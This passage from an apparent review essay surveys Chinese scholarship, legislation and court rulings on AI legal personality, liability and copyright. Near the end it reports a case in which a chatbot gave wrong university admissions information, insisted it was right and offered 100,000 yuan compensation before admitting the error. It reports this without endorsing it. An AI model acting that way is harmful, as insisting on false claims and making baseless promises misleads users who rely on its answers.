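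Shi tested this on the two problems that supporters of personality mentioned most often. With copyright, lawyers can treat a writing or painting robot as a tool and its output as the work of the people who set it up. With self-driving cars, other scholars had proposed rules that needed no new legal subject. One would make the driver of a partly automated car liable for ignoring a request to take over, and the manufacturer liable if the car never made one. Others relied on special compulsory insurance. Shi overlooked Xu's proposal for cars, but this hardly weakens the conclusion, because legislators could set up Xu's fund without making the car a person.

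One problem with Shi's own design for robot personality is that the owner who holds the robot's earnings could also dispose of them, whereas shareholders can't take a company's assets in this way. If the owner had spent the earnings before an accident, only the insurance would be left to pay the victims.

By then the subject had become fashionable. Southwest University of Political Science and Law had opened China's first school of AI law in 2017, and publications had multiplied. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, Liu Yanhong (刘艳红, 2019), a law professor at Southeast University, called much of the research "anti-intellectual" (反智化) because it went against common sense. Liu complained that scholars were calling ordinary machines AI. Liu argued that the robot that killed the Volkswagen worker in 2015 was simply automatic, and that if that accident raised questions about AI, so did every tractor accident.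 Some articles even discussed theft from cash machines as an AI problem, although China had had cash machines since 1987.

Liu also argued that Sophia's citizenship was a publicity stunt, so the question of legal personality that scholars drew from it was a complete pseudo-problem. This is a good reason to ignore Sophia, but it doesn't affect Xu's argument, which rested on the example of companies and on what is useful to people. Liu's practical questions, whether developers would need an AI's consent before changing its program and whether they could still own it, are harder for Xu to answer. A smart car with legal personality would presumably still have an owner who could sell or scrap it, and Xu would need a rule for what then happened to the car's fund.

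Liu also argued that if insurance or a fund pays for the harm, the liability still belongs to humans, not the AI. But shareholders' money becomes the company's once they have paid it in, and legislators could apply the same rule to a car's fund. Shi cited Liu's attack and partly agreed, arguing that lawyers should study existing AI rather than write laws for superhuman machines. Shi still thought AI raised real legal problems in copyright, car accidents and privacy.

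In *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应* (2021), an article on harm caused by AI, Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng of Zhengzhou University agreed with Xu that the law recognises non-human subjects because this serves human interests, but concluded that recognising AI would not. They argued that companies needed personality to gather capital and limit their investors' risk, whereas a robot works without needing rights as an incentive. They also thought it pointless to give a robot a fund, because it has no will of its own with which to manage the money. This argument is weaker against Xu, whose fund only has to pay claims.

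Ning and Li preferred to reform product liability. Designers would be liable alongside manufacturers. If a victim showed from a machine's outward behaviour that its design caused the harm, the designer would have to prove that the design was not defective. Ning and Li kept the exception for development risks, but would not let designers use it for behaviour that a machine learns later. They argued that anyone who builds a machine that learns can foresee that it will make decisions nobody predicted. Their proposal closes much of the gap in Yang Lixin's scheme while keeping the robot legally a thing.

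Scholars still proposed legal personality for AI. Fan Jinxue (范进学) argued in 2022 that the law should adapt to AI's growing abilities by recognising it as a legal subject. *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* (2024) defends a fictional personality because it would serve human interests, which is close to Xu's reasoning. It calls for rules on the AI's property, its human supervisor, its liability, and how its status begins and ends. In *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* (2024), Sun Na (孙那) of Xi'an Jiaotong University proposed giving AI the status of a person with limited civil capacity, such as an older child, with a guardian responsible for it.

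Sun Na's comparison suggests who would pay when Xu's fund runs out. Under Article 1188 of the Civil Code, if a child who has property harms someone, compensation comes first from that property, and the guardian pays the rest. If the same rule applied to AI, victims would recover in full, but only because a human or a company, as guardian, would pay what the fund could not. Victims could get the same result by suing the guardian as the machine's owner.

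Xu's term "instrumental personality" was still in use in 2025, when Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi of Fudan University discussed and rejected the idea in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析*. They cite Xu's 2018 article for the view that AI can become a legal subject if it can act independently and bear responsibility. Shi's summary of the same article instead emphasizes human interests and the comparison with companies.

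Li Ling and colleagues draw their main objection from Kant, for whom a person's worth does not depend on being useful to anyone. They therefore regard "instrumental personality" as a contradiction in terms, though here they cite a 2020 article by Yuan Zeng, not Xu. The objection works only if "personality" means moral dignity, but Xu used the word for a legal status that companies also have. They reply, as Feng Jie did, that companies are groups of people and machines are not, and their argument has the same limits as Feng's.

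They have a better argument about blame. After accidents with surgical robots, they write, operators tend to blame the equipment, manufacturers look for exemptions from product liability, and the patient struggles to get compensation from either. If the robot were a legal subject, both could shift the blame to it. Xu's fund would guarantee the victim some money, but it would also give manufacturers and drivers this excuse unless the law kept them liable.

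### Legislation

While Xu and the others were writing in 2018, China was still drafting its Civil Code. Wang Liming (王利明, 2018), a prominent civil-law scholar at Renmin University, argued in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* that the Code should not make robots civil subjects. Wang reasoned that a robot's algorithms determine what it does, that it cannot yet hold rights or bear duties independently, and that its creator or manager can pay for any harm under existing law. Wang did not rule out legal personality if robots one day thought as well as humans.

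Wang's requests concerned the people AI affects. Wang wanted legal rules on how AI collects personal information, on machines that imitate someone's face or voice, and on who owns data, as well as compulsory insurance for driverless vehicles.

The National People's Congress adopted the Civil Code in May 2020, and it took effect on 1 January 2021. Article 2 keeps the same three kinds of civil subject as the General Provisions of 2017. The legislators did not add robots, although scholars had been proposing it for three years. They did meet one of Wang's concerns. Article 1019 forbids anyone to infringe a person's right to their likeness by forging it with information technology, and Article 1023 extends similar protection to voices. In *New Challenges Posed by Robots to China’s Civil Code*, Wang (2022) again called for a Code that kept up with AI.

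A special law on AI could also have created a new legal subject. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a draft of such a law, written by scholars as a suggestion to legislators, and not a government bill. One of its seven drafters, Han Xuzhi, had published an article called "AI is not a person" (人工智能不是人) in 2019, and the draft does not treat AI as a person either. It defines AI as a technology, and the developers, providers and users who owe duties under it are all "individuals and organizations".

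The draft's rules on liability depend on who did what:

- The provider of an AI product or service is liable for harm if it failed to meet its obligations under the law.
- For "critical AI", which the state would regulate more strictly, the provider is liable unless it can prove that it was not at fault.
- A user who was at fault is liable, and so is a developer or provider whose breach of duty contributed.
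- If an AI product is defective, the victim can also claim from its producer or seller.

The draft also deals with compensation, the question that caused Xu so much trouble. If the provider or user has insurance, the victim can claim from the insurer, and whoever is liable for the harm must pay what the insurance does not cover. In the earlier invented case of a cyclist with losses of 3 million yuan, a provider that was at fault and insured for 1 million would owe the other 2 million itself. The draft lets other laws cap compensation for harm by critical AI, but the cap would not protect a developer or provider that had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The draft thus allows for both insurance and a limit on liability, which were the attractions of Xu's fund, without creating a new legal subject. However, it only encourages companies to insure, so some victims' compensation would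 depend on whether the provider could pay.

China still had no general AI law in June 2026, when Sun Xiaoxia (孫笑俠, 2026), of Zhejiang University, published *中國人工智能立法*, an article on how to write one. According to Sun, China had committed to more research on AI legislation and would then move to drafting. Sun distinguishes what an AI can do from what it understands. Because legal responsibility usually depends on understanding and control, Sun would leave liability mainly with developers, deployers and users, however capable the AI is.

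Sun Xiaoxia considered a limited personality for highly autonomous AI in the future, to assign liability and spread risk more effectively, not to make AI a subject in its own right. This is close to Xu's reasoning, although Sun does not cite Xu. But a machine that owes damages in its own name is a legal subject in civil law, whatever the reason for the arrangement, so Sun's distinction describes the purpose of the arrangement more accurately than its legal effect.

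The European Parliament itself abandoned the idea of an electronic person in October 2020, when it stated in a resolution that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU's 2024 product liability directive counts software as a product, so victims can claim against manufacturers and other businesses.

### The courts

Chinese judges first faced the question in copyright cases. On 25 April 2019, in case no. (2018) 京0491民初239号, the Beijing Internet Court decided a claim by the Beijing Film Law Firm against the search company Baidu over an article that contained figures made by software. According to Managing IP's *China*, the court held that only something created by a natural person can be a "work" under copyright law. A Mondaq article adds that the software's developer did not count as the author of the report that the software generated. The court held that the software's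 user was not the author either.

The same court, the Beijing Internet Court, did find a human author four years later, in *Li v. Liu* (2023). The plaintiff had used Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, to make a picture of a young woman at dusk, and posted it online. The defendant cut off the plaintiff's watermark and used the picture to illustrate an article. According to the court's summary in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), the plaintiff chose the models, wrote the prompts and adjusted the settings, and changing some of these produced a different picture. The judges took this as evidence of the plaintiff's own aesthetic choices and held that copyright protected the picture. They added that only natural persons, juridical persons and unincorporated organisations can be authors, which excludes the model.

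Both rulings hold that AI cannot be an author, but they differ on how much a human must contribute. Shi predicted that courts could protect machine-made pictures without making the machine a legal person, and the 2023 ruling did so.

A case about a chatbot, reported in 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), raised the question of legal status more directly. In June 2025 a user asked the chatbot about applying to a university and received wrong information about one of its campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. After the user showed it the university's admissions information, it admitted the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued the company that ran the chatbot there, claiming 9,999 yuan.

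The court dismissed the claim. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates the ruling to December 2025, while Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026. Neither side appealed. The judges held that AI is not a civil subject and so cannot make a declaration of intent (意思表示), a statement by which someone takes on a legal obligation. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, commented in the same newspaper that the court based this on the Civil Code's rules on civil subjects and declarations of intent.

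The promise did not bind the company either. The court held that AI cannot act as anyone's messenger, agent or representative, which rules out Guo Shaofei's idea of a care robot that shops as its user's agent. The company had also not used the chatbot to make a promise of its own or shown that it was willing to be bound by what the chatbot wrote, and the user had no good reason to rely on a randomly generated offer. A shop that deliberately uses a chatbot to quote its prices might well lose on these points, but the promise would then bind the shop rather than the chatbot.

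On compensation, the Hangzhou judges departed from Yang Lixin's approach. They classified the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the company was liable only if it had been at fault. They found no fault because the company had displayed clear warnings and used standard techniques to improve accuracy. The user had also not proved any loss.

The court required fault partly because providers cannot adequately foresee or control what generative AI produces. In 2017 the European Parliament had treated the same unpredictability as a problem for victims, and Ning and Li regarded it as a risk that designers should bear. The Hangzhou court counted it in the company's favour. That may be reasonable for a wrong answer about a university campus, and the court stressed that such information is not usually highly dangerous. It would be much harder to justify for a machine that can physically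 injure someone.

The courts' approach to robots of that kind is less developed. In June 2026 Wang Jiangqiao, a member of the adjudication committee of the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, outlined "layered liability" for harm caused by AI-powered robots (Li 2026, *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms*). By then companies were using autonomous robots in factories and warehouses. Wang's remarks show how judges were preparing for such cases but do not have the force of a judgment.
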